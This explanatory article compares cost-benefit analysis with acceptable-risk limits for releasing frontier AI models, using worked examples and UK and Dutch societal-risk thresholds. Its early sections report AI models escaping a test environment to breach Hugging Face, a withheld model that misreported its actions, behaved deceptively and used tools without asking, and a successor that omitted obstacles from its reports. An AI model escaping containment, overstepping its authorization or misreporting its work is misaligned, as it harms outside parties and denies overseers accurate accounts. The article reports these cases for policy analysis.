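# Cost-benefit analysis or acceptable-risk criteria as the basis for deploying high-risk AI models

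## What is decided when a powerful AI model is released, and what are the two ways of deciding it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models that companies have built. Before a company releases one, somebody has to judge whether its dangers are worth accepting. One way to decide is cost-benefit analysis, in which the decision-maker adds up the expected benefits and harms of the release and goes ahead if the benefits outweigh the harms. The other is to use acceptable-risk criteria, which set a limit on the risk in advance. The developer must then show that the model's risk is below that limit before releasing it. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so the choice between them can determine whether the model is released.

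### Frontier models and their deployment

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work in many settings, such as creating text, images or audio (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*). A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. That level keeps rising, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* was using the term for GPT-6.2 Astra.

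Deployment means making a model available for use. External deployment makes it available outside the developer's company, to people who use it through an app or firms that build it into their own products. Internal deployment makes it available only within the company.

A developer deploying a model externally usually chooses who gets it, with which abilities and behind which safeguards, not just whether to release it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

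According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and little is known about how they decide to do so. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, has a separate section on internal deployment.

An AI model can harm people outside the company that developed it even before it is released. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated. Because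 the models were being tested, this is a borderline case of "internal deployment", but it harmed an outside company, and customers could not yet buy the unnamed model. That August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### Few decisions, many people

Koessler and colleagues argue that the risks of frontier AI could stem largely from a small number of decisions by frontier companies, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy the finished model. OpenAI faced both kinds of decision in the summer of 2026. It paused a large training run for future versions of GPT-6 Astra before releasing that model, and restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

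A single release decision can affect a large part of the world's population. OpenAI released GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October 2026, according to the Polish news article *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* (GeekWeek). The later GPT-6.2 models also went into Microsoft's office software and GitHub's programming tools, so people may be working with a model whose developer they never chose.

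The severe harms reach even further, because they can fall on people who don't use the model. A hospital that never bought the developer's product can still lose its records to an attacker who used it.

Discussion of severe harm centres on biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control:

- Biological misuse is the use of a model to make or obtain a biological weapon; in 2025 several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would meaningfully help novices do so, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.
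- Cyber misuse is the use of a model to attack computer systems, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "critical" on this count, which Axios explains as a potential ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.
- Loss of control is the case in which an AI system evades the people in charge of it and causes large-scale harm on its own, a concern that Koessler and colleagues in 2024 called more speculative than misuse.

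### Risk and residual risk

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A person must know both to compare, for example, a one-in-ten chance of a short service outage with a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic.

The definition of risk used here excludes benefits. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards that differ on this point. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm. The narrower sense is better for comparing the two decision methods because they disagree about whether benefits may offset harms, and a definition that combined benefits and harms would hide that disagreement.

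Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Safeguards on an AI model include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and restricting who may use it. Residual risk is what matters at release, since the public uses the model with its safeguards on. It is harder to estimate than the risk from the model without safeguards, because the estimate depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them.

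### The two decision rules

Cost-benefit analysis is a method that adds up the expected gains and losses of an action to everyone affected and favours the option with the largest net gain. "Expected" has a technical meaning here: each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely disaster enters the sum at a small fraction of its full size. Where the only options are to release the model or withhold it, the method comes down to one line:

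> Release if expected benefits exceed expected harms.

Google published a similar rule in 2018. Where an AI application carried a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", so benefits only slightly greater than the risks would not be enough. Koessler and colleagues, who quote the passage, remark that much depends on how Google applies it.

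A risk acceptance criterion is any rule that states when a risk may be accepted, whether numerical or not. Such a rule might accept a risk if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the people exposed have consented. The most direct kind is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, which regulators in aviation and nuclear power write down as a number. Applied to AI models, it reads:

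> Release only if the risk is shown to be below a limit.

Ziosi and colleagues describe how standard risk management applies such a rule. The organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, then analyses the risk and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and assesses again until the risk is acceptable. If the risk never becomes acceptable, the organisation halts the deployment, or recalls the model if it is already on the market.

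The gap between the two rules is easy to understate, since both require somebody to estimate harms. What separates them most is the role of benefits. In a cost-benefit analysis a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite harm, so a model that promises cures for common diseases may carry more risk than a model that drafts advertisements. Under a fixed limit both models face the same bar. (Benefits may still have influenced whoever chose the limit. Koessler and colleagues think they are the key consideration at that stage.)

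The two methods also differ in how they handle weak evidence. An analyst who weighs costs and benefits uses the best estimate available, even a poor one, and still gets an answer. Under an acceptable-risk limit, the developer must produce evidence that the risk is low enough, and may not release the model if it can't.

The two rules agree on most products. An ordinary office program, for example, brings some benefit and almost no risk of severe harm, so it passes both. A nearly worthless product with a small risk can stay under the risk limit but fail the cost-benefit test, because its expected harm is greater than its benefit. The opposite disagreement is the one that matters for frontier models. A product that is very useful to very many people, but has a small chance of killing a great number of them, can pass the cost-benefit test and still exceed the risk limit.

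### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent decision by OpenAI had the form of the second rule. On 28 September 2026 the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in reporting its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and that it showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The model could also use outside tools or services without asking the user, even when that might be unsafe.

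Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and having it push on through obstacles, but presented this as something engineers must balance when they build the model. The stated reason for withholding the model was that it had failed to meet a standard, and Jain did not claim that its expected harms exceeded its expected benefits.

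In remarks reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said development inside the company should also be safe, but the "extremely high bar" applied to what OpenAI ships to users.

It is difficult for outsiders to tell how high the bar is, because Jain's statement gave no figure. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The successor did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to OpenAI's safety document, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Honest reporting was one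 of the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have improved on that withheld model, since the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider still cannot tell what score would have been good enough. The case is evidence that a leading developer will cite a safety bar to justify withholding a model, but much weaker evidence that the bar was fixed in advance.

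### The example release

Real cases like this one come without the numbers that a comparison of the two rules needs. An invented case, the example release, supplies them. A developer has finished a frontier model and put its safeguards in place, and must now either release it to the public or withhold it. Release would have these effects in the first year:

| Effect of release | Size in the first year |
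|---|---|
| Benefit to users, beyond what they pay | $20 billion |
| Profit to the developer | $5 billion |
| Added chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people | 1 in 10,000 |

If the developer withholds the model, none of these effects occurs. The people the attack would kill might not be users of the model, and they have no share in the profit.

All the figures in this example are invented, but people in the field do consider probabilities of this size. To illustrate what a company might accept when it deploys a system, Koessler and colleagues imagine a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. That is also 1 in 10,000, though for acquiring the weapon and not for completing an attack. The invented example is also unrealistic because it treats the probability as known, whereas Koessler and colleagues consider present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

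On these facts, the two rules give opposite answers. Cost-benefit analysis favours release when it uses the sort of money value governments put on a life saved, but the kind of limit safety regulators set for accidents with many deaths forbids it.

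## How would a cost-benefit analysis decide whether to release a model?

The example release passes a cost-benefit analysis by a wide margin. To reach that result, an analyst lists the options and their effects on everyone, estimates how likely those effects are, and converts them into money. The analyst then discounts future effects, adds everything up, and varies the assumptions to see whether the result changes. The arithmetic is simple, and most disagreement is about the inputs.

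### Options, effects and probabilities

A developer can release the model, withhold it, release it without its most dangerous abilities, or delay the release to run more tests. A cost-benefit analysis can rank only the options it includes. If it compares only releasing now with withholding, it may favor releasing now even when releasing three months later would be better.

The analyst compares every option with what would happen without the release. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, most users would get most of the benefit anyway, so only the improvement counts as a benefit. Likewise, if an attacker could do equal damage with the rival's model, the release adds no risk. The figures in the example release are all differences from what would happen without it.

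The effects include those on people who never use the model. A subscription fee is a cost to the user and income to the developer, so it cancels out in a sum over the whole of society. That leaves the value users get beyond the fee ($20 billion in the example) and the developer's profit ($5 billion). Adding the developer's revenue to these amounts would count the same money twice.

The example also leaves out small accidents, which a full list of harms would include. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) cites AI agents that have leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. He expects such accidents to become routine because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. None would be a catastrophe, but he argues that enough of them could make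 the net benefit of AI negative.

Probabilities are the hardest input to estimate. Analysts can estimate the rate of common accidents from records, but there are none for mass-casualty attacks that used an AI model. Insurers have faced a similar gap with terrorism. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. That would help analysts estimate the size of a loss. Its probability is much harder to estimate, and if that estimate is unreliable, so is the result of the cost-benefit analysis.

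### The value of a statistical life

Analysts use the value of a statistical life to express deaths in dollars, so that they can be weighed against profits. It is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in that group.

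Economists infer such figures mainly from what people do, for example from the extra pay workers get in more dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation publishes an official figure and updates it for changes in prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The calculations below use $13 million.

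*How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a newsletter article from Platypus Economics, uses airbags to explain the same trade. Federal law requires airbags in new American cars, and they add several hundred dollars to the price. This spending slightly lowers the risk of death for many drivers, and nobody knows in advance whose life it will save.

### The sum for the example release

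The formula for an option's expected net benefit is:

> Expected net benefit = sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability × (benefits − costs)

The example has only two outcomes, an attack or no attack, and the benefits are the same in both. If B is the benefit, p the probability of the attack and L the loss it would cause, the formula shrinks to:

> Expected net benefit = B − (p × L)

The benefit, B, is $25 billion. The loss, L, is 100,000 deaths valued at $13 million each, or $1.3 trillion. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $130 million, or ten deaths. The expected net benefit is therefore about $24.9 billion, so the analysis favours release.

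The break-even probability is the value of p at which the expected loss equals the benefit:

> Break-even probability = B ÷ L = $25 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion ≈ 1.9%

So release would still come out ahead of withholding if the chance of 100,000 deaths were 1 in 60. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is about 190 times smaller than the break-even value, so a moderate error in the estimate would not matter. A sensitivity test extends this check to the other inputs:

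| Change in the assumptions | Expected harm | Expected net benefit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.13 billion | $24.87 billion | 1.9% |
| $14.2 million per life | $0.14 billion | $24.86 billion | 1.8% |
| Attack ten times as likely | $1.3 billion | $23.7 billion | 1.9% |
| Ten times as many deaths | $1.3 billion | $23.7 billion | 0.19% |
| One-tenth of the benefits | $0.13 billion | $2.37 billion | 0.19% |
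| All three tenfold changes together | $13 billion | −$10.5 billion | 0.019% |

A tenfold error in any one input doesn't change the decision, but tenfold errors in three at once do. Such a combination is plausible because so little is known about each of these inputs for a real model. The choice between the two official values of a life makes little difference.

Discounting makes no difference to the example because all the effects occur in the first year. To discount later effects, the analyst divides each one by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until it occurs. A loss of $1.3 trillion ten years from now counts as about $970 billion at a rate of 3%, and about $660 billion at 7%. A higher rate therefore strengthens the case for releasing a model whose profits would come well before its harms.

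### The Kaldor-Hicks test

The usual justification for weighing one person's gains against another person's losses is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The test is much weaker than a requirement that nobody end up worse off, which almost no large project could meet.

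The example release passes easily. If everyone at risk lived in the United States, which has about 340 million people, each would face an added chance of death of roughly 1 in 34 million. At $13 million per life, that risk is valued at 38 cents a person. Users and the developer could pay everyone that amount for about $130 million, or roughly 0.5% of their $25 billion.

The example passes the test only if the analyst applies it to the risk, before anyone knows whether the attack will happen. After an attack, the loss would be $1.3 trillion, more than fifty times the winners' total gains, and nobody could compensate the dead. Because the compensation is hypothetical, the method can also approve a release that profits some people and endangers others.

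### Restricted release

The calculation so far compares only full release and withholding, but a developer could also restrict some of the model's abilities. Suppose the abilities an attacker would need are worth $50 million a year to ordinary users, and keeping them from the public would remove 90% of the risk. A restricted release would then give up $50 million in benefits and avoid $117 million in expected harm, making it $67 million better than full release and nearly $25 billion better than withholding. OpenAI took this approach when it limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

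The restriction is worthwhile only because it costs little. If those abilities were worth $200 million to ordinary users, cost-benefit analysis would favour full release, even though the restriction would still remove nine-tenths of the risk. In this example, no safeguard is worth more than $130 million, about half of one percent of the benefits.

### The value of waiting

A developer that delays release may learn something in the meantime. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the gain from being able to learn before making an irreversible choice.

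Suppose the danger in the example comes from a possible flaw in the safeguards. If the flaw exists, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10; if it doesn't, there is no danger. A month of testing would show for certain whether the flaw exists, and the developer would then release the model only if the safeguards were sound. The month costs one-twelfth of the year's benefits. Whether the test is worth that depends on how likely the flaw is:

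| Chance that the flaw exists | Overall chance of an attack | Release now | Test for a month first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $24.87 billion | $22.89 billion |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | $18.5 billion | $21.8 billion |

Waiting is worse than immediate release at the original risk of 1 in 10,000, but better by more than $3 billion at a risk of 1 in 200 (0.5%). An analyst who compared release only with withholding would still approve immediate release at the higher risk, because it is well below the break-even probability of 1.9%. The break-even probability is a poor guide whenever delay is possible, because a risk below it means only that release is better than never releasing.

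The result also depends heavily on whether a delay destroys benefits or only postpones them. If the model's whole first year of benefits started a month later, the delay would cost about $62 million at a discount rate of 3%. Testing would then be worthwhile even for the 1-in-1,000 flaw, since the information is worth about $105 million. At 7%, the delay would cost about $141 million, and testing would again not be worthwhile. Better models soon replace frontier models, so a late release probably loses a good part of its benefits permanently.

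The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the same problem for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may also cause a disaster at an unknown time. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

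Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster later on. If the damage from a disaster is proportional to the productivity gains, faster growth of the new technology calls for slower adoption. Larger gains then come with larger potential damage, which makes it more valuable to learn about the technology before adopting it. Private firms that don't bear all the damage adopt too quickly.

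The case for slow adoption depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, they learn as time passes, whether or not many people use the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion tends to reverse when people discover harms only through real use. Delaying adoption then also delays discovery, so faster adoption can be better, especially if society can undo it.

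Both conditions hold for some frontier models. Developers learn from real use because the public tries things that testers never thought of. They can also withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers, though they cannot recover copies that people have downloaded. Gans's argument for early release is therefore strongest for models that stay under the developer's control and whose likely harms are small enough to recover from. It is a weak argument for learning about a biological attack by experience. A small, restricted release may be a good compromise because it produces some evidence from real use while few people can do damage.

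Delaying a release also helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* concludes that measures which make dangerous AI capabilities more expensive to acquire, such as export controls, delay access only for a limited time. It recommends using that time to build defences against the harms themselves. The same reasoning applies to a developer that holds back a model while its rivals catch up. If neither the developer nor anyone else uses the delay to test or prepare, society loses the model's benefits in the meantime and faces the same danger a few months later.

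### How governments use the method

The US federal government has required cost-benefit analysis of its major regulations for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant new rules and to adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, as far as the law allows. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the results. The order was still in use in July 2026, when OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) marked which proposals were "economically significant", a category that includes any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

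Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), of which OIRA is part, contains instructions for the analysis. OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 version with a new one, which covered matters such as uncertainty, discount rates and the distribution of effects, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a later journal article, reports that OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and restored the old one.

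The change matters most for distant harms. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version had a main rate of 2%. The $1.3 trillion loss ten years from now would count as nearly $1.1 trillion at 2%, compared with $970 billion at 3% and $660 billion at 7%. The 2003 version does allow for the value of waiting, advising agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lack data and a mistake would be costly to reverse.

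A newer policy limits the costs of regulation without counting its benefits. Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, calls this the "one-in, ten-out" initiative and calls for Congress to make such reforms permanent. The requirement can obstruct a new rule even if its benefits would far exceed its costs.

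Governments also apply the method to spending. For example, USDOT (2024) gives applicants for its transport grants a guide to benefit-cost analysis. But these requirements apply to public agencies and people who want public money, so a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have to follow them. They would matter to frontier AI if a federal agency proposed a rule on releases, because the agency would normally have to show that the rule's benefits justified delaying or preventing the benefits of a release.

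### Applications to AI

Economists have mostly used the method to ask how much society should spend on AI safety, not whether a company should release a given model. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of life that implies each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, he calculates, it could justify spending 5% of national output on safety every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model at least 1% is justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. (Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses, but he wrote the paper before the move.)

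Jones's estimate shows that cost-benefit analysis can favour caution. The example release passes easily because its risk is small and its benefits are large. When the danger is to everyone alive, as in Jones's estimate, the same method justifies spending enormous sums on prevention.

In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 RAND report, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger asked what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI harms to justify the costs. They used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to get a range of possible losses, and described AI incidents that would cost anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more.

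The question is useful when data are poor because an analyst can answer it without first settling on a probability. Suppose a developer could monitor the example model more closely for $50 million a year. Dividing that by the $1.3 trillion loss gives about 1 in 26,000. The monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least that much, a little over a third of the 1-in-10,000 risk. For an incident that would cost $5 billion, the same monitoring would have to lower the chance by one percentage point. Someone still has to judge whether such a reduction is realistic, but that is easier to debate than the exact probability of a disaster.

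The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed another way to limit the damage from bad estimates. For the risks of AI systems that automate AI research, it favours policies that would do some good even if those risks never appear, and that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Because their costs are low and some of their benefits are certain, such policies pass a cost-benefit test across a wide range of probabilities. Withholding a valuable model costs much more, so whether it passes the test depends far more on the estimate of risk.

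### The case for the method and the main objections

The best argument for cost-benefit analysis is that it counts what people lose when a developer withholds a model. In the example, users and the developer lose $25 billion. If part of the users' benefit came from better medical treatment, some of that loss would be in health or lives. Safety reviewers could easily forget the patients who would have recovered, because nobody could name them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly argues that drastic policy measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

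The method also makes people state their disagreements precisely. Someone who thinks the example release is reckless can argue that the attack is more likely than 1 in 10,000, that it would kill more people than assumed, or that the benefits are overstated. Each claim changes an input to the calculation, so anyone can check whether it changes the result. A critic who accepts every input and still opposes the release has to reject the method itself.

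Many people reject putting a dollar value on lives, some because they think lives have no price. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that turning lives, health and nature into dollar amounts misrepresents why people value them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends the practice in *Valuing Life* (2014). He replies that the official figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price of a person, and that everyone makes choices of that kind. A government that refuses to put a number on risk still has to decide how much to spend on safer roads, and that decision implies a number.

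Sunstein's reply is convincing for road safety but less so for the example release. Workers in dangerous jobs accept the risk in exchange for pay, and drivers get the use of the road, but the people killed in an AI-assisted attack may have neither agreed to the risk nor gained anything from it. The value of a statistical life is also based on deaths that happen one at a time. An attack that killed 100,000 people at once could overwhelm hospitals, shut down cities and frighten whole countries, and multiplying that value by 100,000 leaves out these losses. An analyst can add them, and doubling the total loss to $2.6 trillion would still leave the example far in favour of release, but that doesn't solve the problem of consent.

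Another objection is that cost-benefit analysis leaves out effects that are hard to measure. Profits and subscription fees have exact figures, but a loss of privacy or of trust in public information does not, and an analyst may treat a missing number as zero. Defenders answer that a good analysis describes such effects in words and then applies a break-even test, as Sunstein recommends in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). In the example, the unmeasured harms would have to amount to $24.9 billion a year to change the decision.

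US regulators have sometimes based decisions on effects they couldn't measure. In 2014 USDOT required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the measurable costs exceeded the measurable benefits. Many of the people killed by reversing cars were small children, often with a parent at the wheel, and the department judged that its figures didn't capture enough of the harm. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore take such effects into account if officials are willing to use their judgement. That judgement is harder with frontier models because both the costs and the benefits include large effects that nobody can price well, such as the erosion of public trust or a scientific discovery that a model might bring forward by ten years.

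## How do safety engineers decide that a risk is acceptable?

The example release passed a cost-benefit analysis because its expected harm was small next to its benefits. Safety engineers would instead compare its risk with a limit set in advance. Britain and the Netherlands both have such limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The release's risk would be a thousand times the British limit and a billion times the Dutch one.

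### From hazard to decision

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a tank of chlorine next to a housing estate. Engineers first list the hazards and trace how each could lead to an accident. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of diagram that aviation and nuclear engineers use for this. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a leak, and branches into what could follow. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

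Engineers can also use the diagrams to calculate how likely an accident is. Suppose the tank leaks once every ten years on average. An automatic valve should stop the leak but fails one time in 20, and the wind blows towards the houses one time in five. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that the gas reaches the houses.

If the gas would kill 50 people, that risk is too high by British standards. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people or more. So the engineers add a second valve with the same failure rate, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 20,000 a year, under the limit. The new estimate is correct only if the two valves fail independently. If both need the same power supply, a single power cut disables both,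 and the second valve reduces the risk much less than estimated.

The burden of proof is on the operator. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of large chemical sites and since withdrawn, summarizes the operator's task as two questions: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done so? An operator with no data on its valve cannot count on it, even if the valve is excellent.

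Sometimes no safeguard is good enough. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, in 1967. The substance turns from a solid straight into vapour, so exposure to it is very difficult to control. HSE notes that such bans are relatively rare.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known limit in aviation comes from an advisory circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler and colleagues report. The limit applies to each type of such failure separately. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, one type of failure exactly at the limit would occur about once every 20 years.

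Nuclear regulators in the UK use limits on a person's yearly chance of death. A risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable, meaning that people put up with it for the sake of its benefits, on condition that the operator keeps reducing it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took the upper limit from its earlier work on nuclear power stations, where it set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE now uses these figures as a guide for other industries.

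HSE regards any risk above the upper limit as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, on the principle that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. In the tolerable region below that limit, the regulator compares the cost of each safeguard with how much it reduces the risk.

HSE calls the limits guidelines to interpret with common sense, and allows an activity above the upper limit to continue for "exceptional reasons". It also says that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from the use of gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, and even construction workers faced a risk of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. In 2024, HSE's web page for the document, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, still presented its approach as the one inspectors use.

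### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person dies from the activity. The example release is expected to cause ten deaths a year. Spread over a world population of about 8 billion, that is a risk of 1 in 800 million per person, which is 800 times lower than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

Societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people. Regulators limit it separately from the risk to each individual because an activity can pose a tiny risk to any one person and still cause a disaster that a whole country would find unacceptable. HSE's example is the political response to a railway disaster.

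Engineers show societal risk on an FN-curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. A regulator's limit is a line that slopes down to the right, so larger accidents must be rarer. On the usual logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that the maximum allowed frequency falls by a factor of ten when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten, while a slope of −2 means that it falls by a factor of a hundred.

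### Two societal limits applied to the example release

HSE's 2001 document gives only one point on the British line, the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites extends it with a slope of −1. Multiplying the frequency by the number of deaths then always gives the same result:

> F × N = (1 ÷ 5,000) × 50 = 0.01

For 100,000 deaths, the permitted frequency is 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. The example release carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the limit.

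The Dutch rule for nuclear plants is in Article 18 of a government decree, *Besluit van 8 juli 2002 tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties* (Staatsblad, 2002). The government may refuse a permit if the chance of an accident that promptly kills at least 10 people outside the plant is above 1 in 100,000 a year (10⁻⁵). For n times as many deaths, the chance must be n² times smaller, which is a slope of −2:

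> F = 10⁻⁵ ÷ n², for 10 × n deaths

For 100,000 deaths, n is 10,000 and n² is 100 million. The permitted frequency is therefore 10⁻¹³ a year, or 1 in 10 trillion, and the example release exceeds it by a factor of a billion.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
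| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

The rules differ by a factor of 100 for 10 deaths and by a factor of a million for 100,000, mostly because their slopes differ. A slope of −1 treats one accident with 1,000 deaths like 1,000 accidents with one death each, while a slope of −2 adds a heavy penalty for size. In its guidance, HSE cites research that questioned this penalty and tells inspectors to judge safeguards by the expected number of deaths.

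Other regulators disagree just as widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A developer told to use other industries' limits would also need to know which industry and country to follow.

Both rules are also weaker in law than they look from the arithmetic. The Dutch decree says that the government *must* refuse a permit if the radiation doses from foreseeable accidents are too high, but only that it *may* refuse one over the chance of many deaths. When HSE wrote its guidance for chemical sites, its policy was to ask operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily, rather than enforce reductions, where societal risk was the only problem. This matters for the example release, which fails only on societal risk.

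### The dispute over using these limits for a worldwide product

HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. It may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and an AI model has less in common with a chemical works than either of those does.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single activity. The British limit covers one site. A thousand sites, each exactly at the limit of 1 in 10 million, would together create a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of 100,000 deaths, the same as the example release. Someone who sees the release as a service to the whole world could reasonably compare it with all those sites together. But the release is also one of many, and twenty models like it in use at once would bring the yearly chance of such an attack to about 1 in 500.

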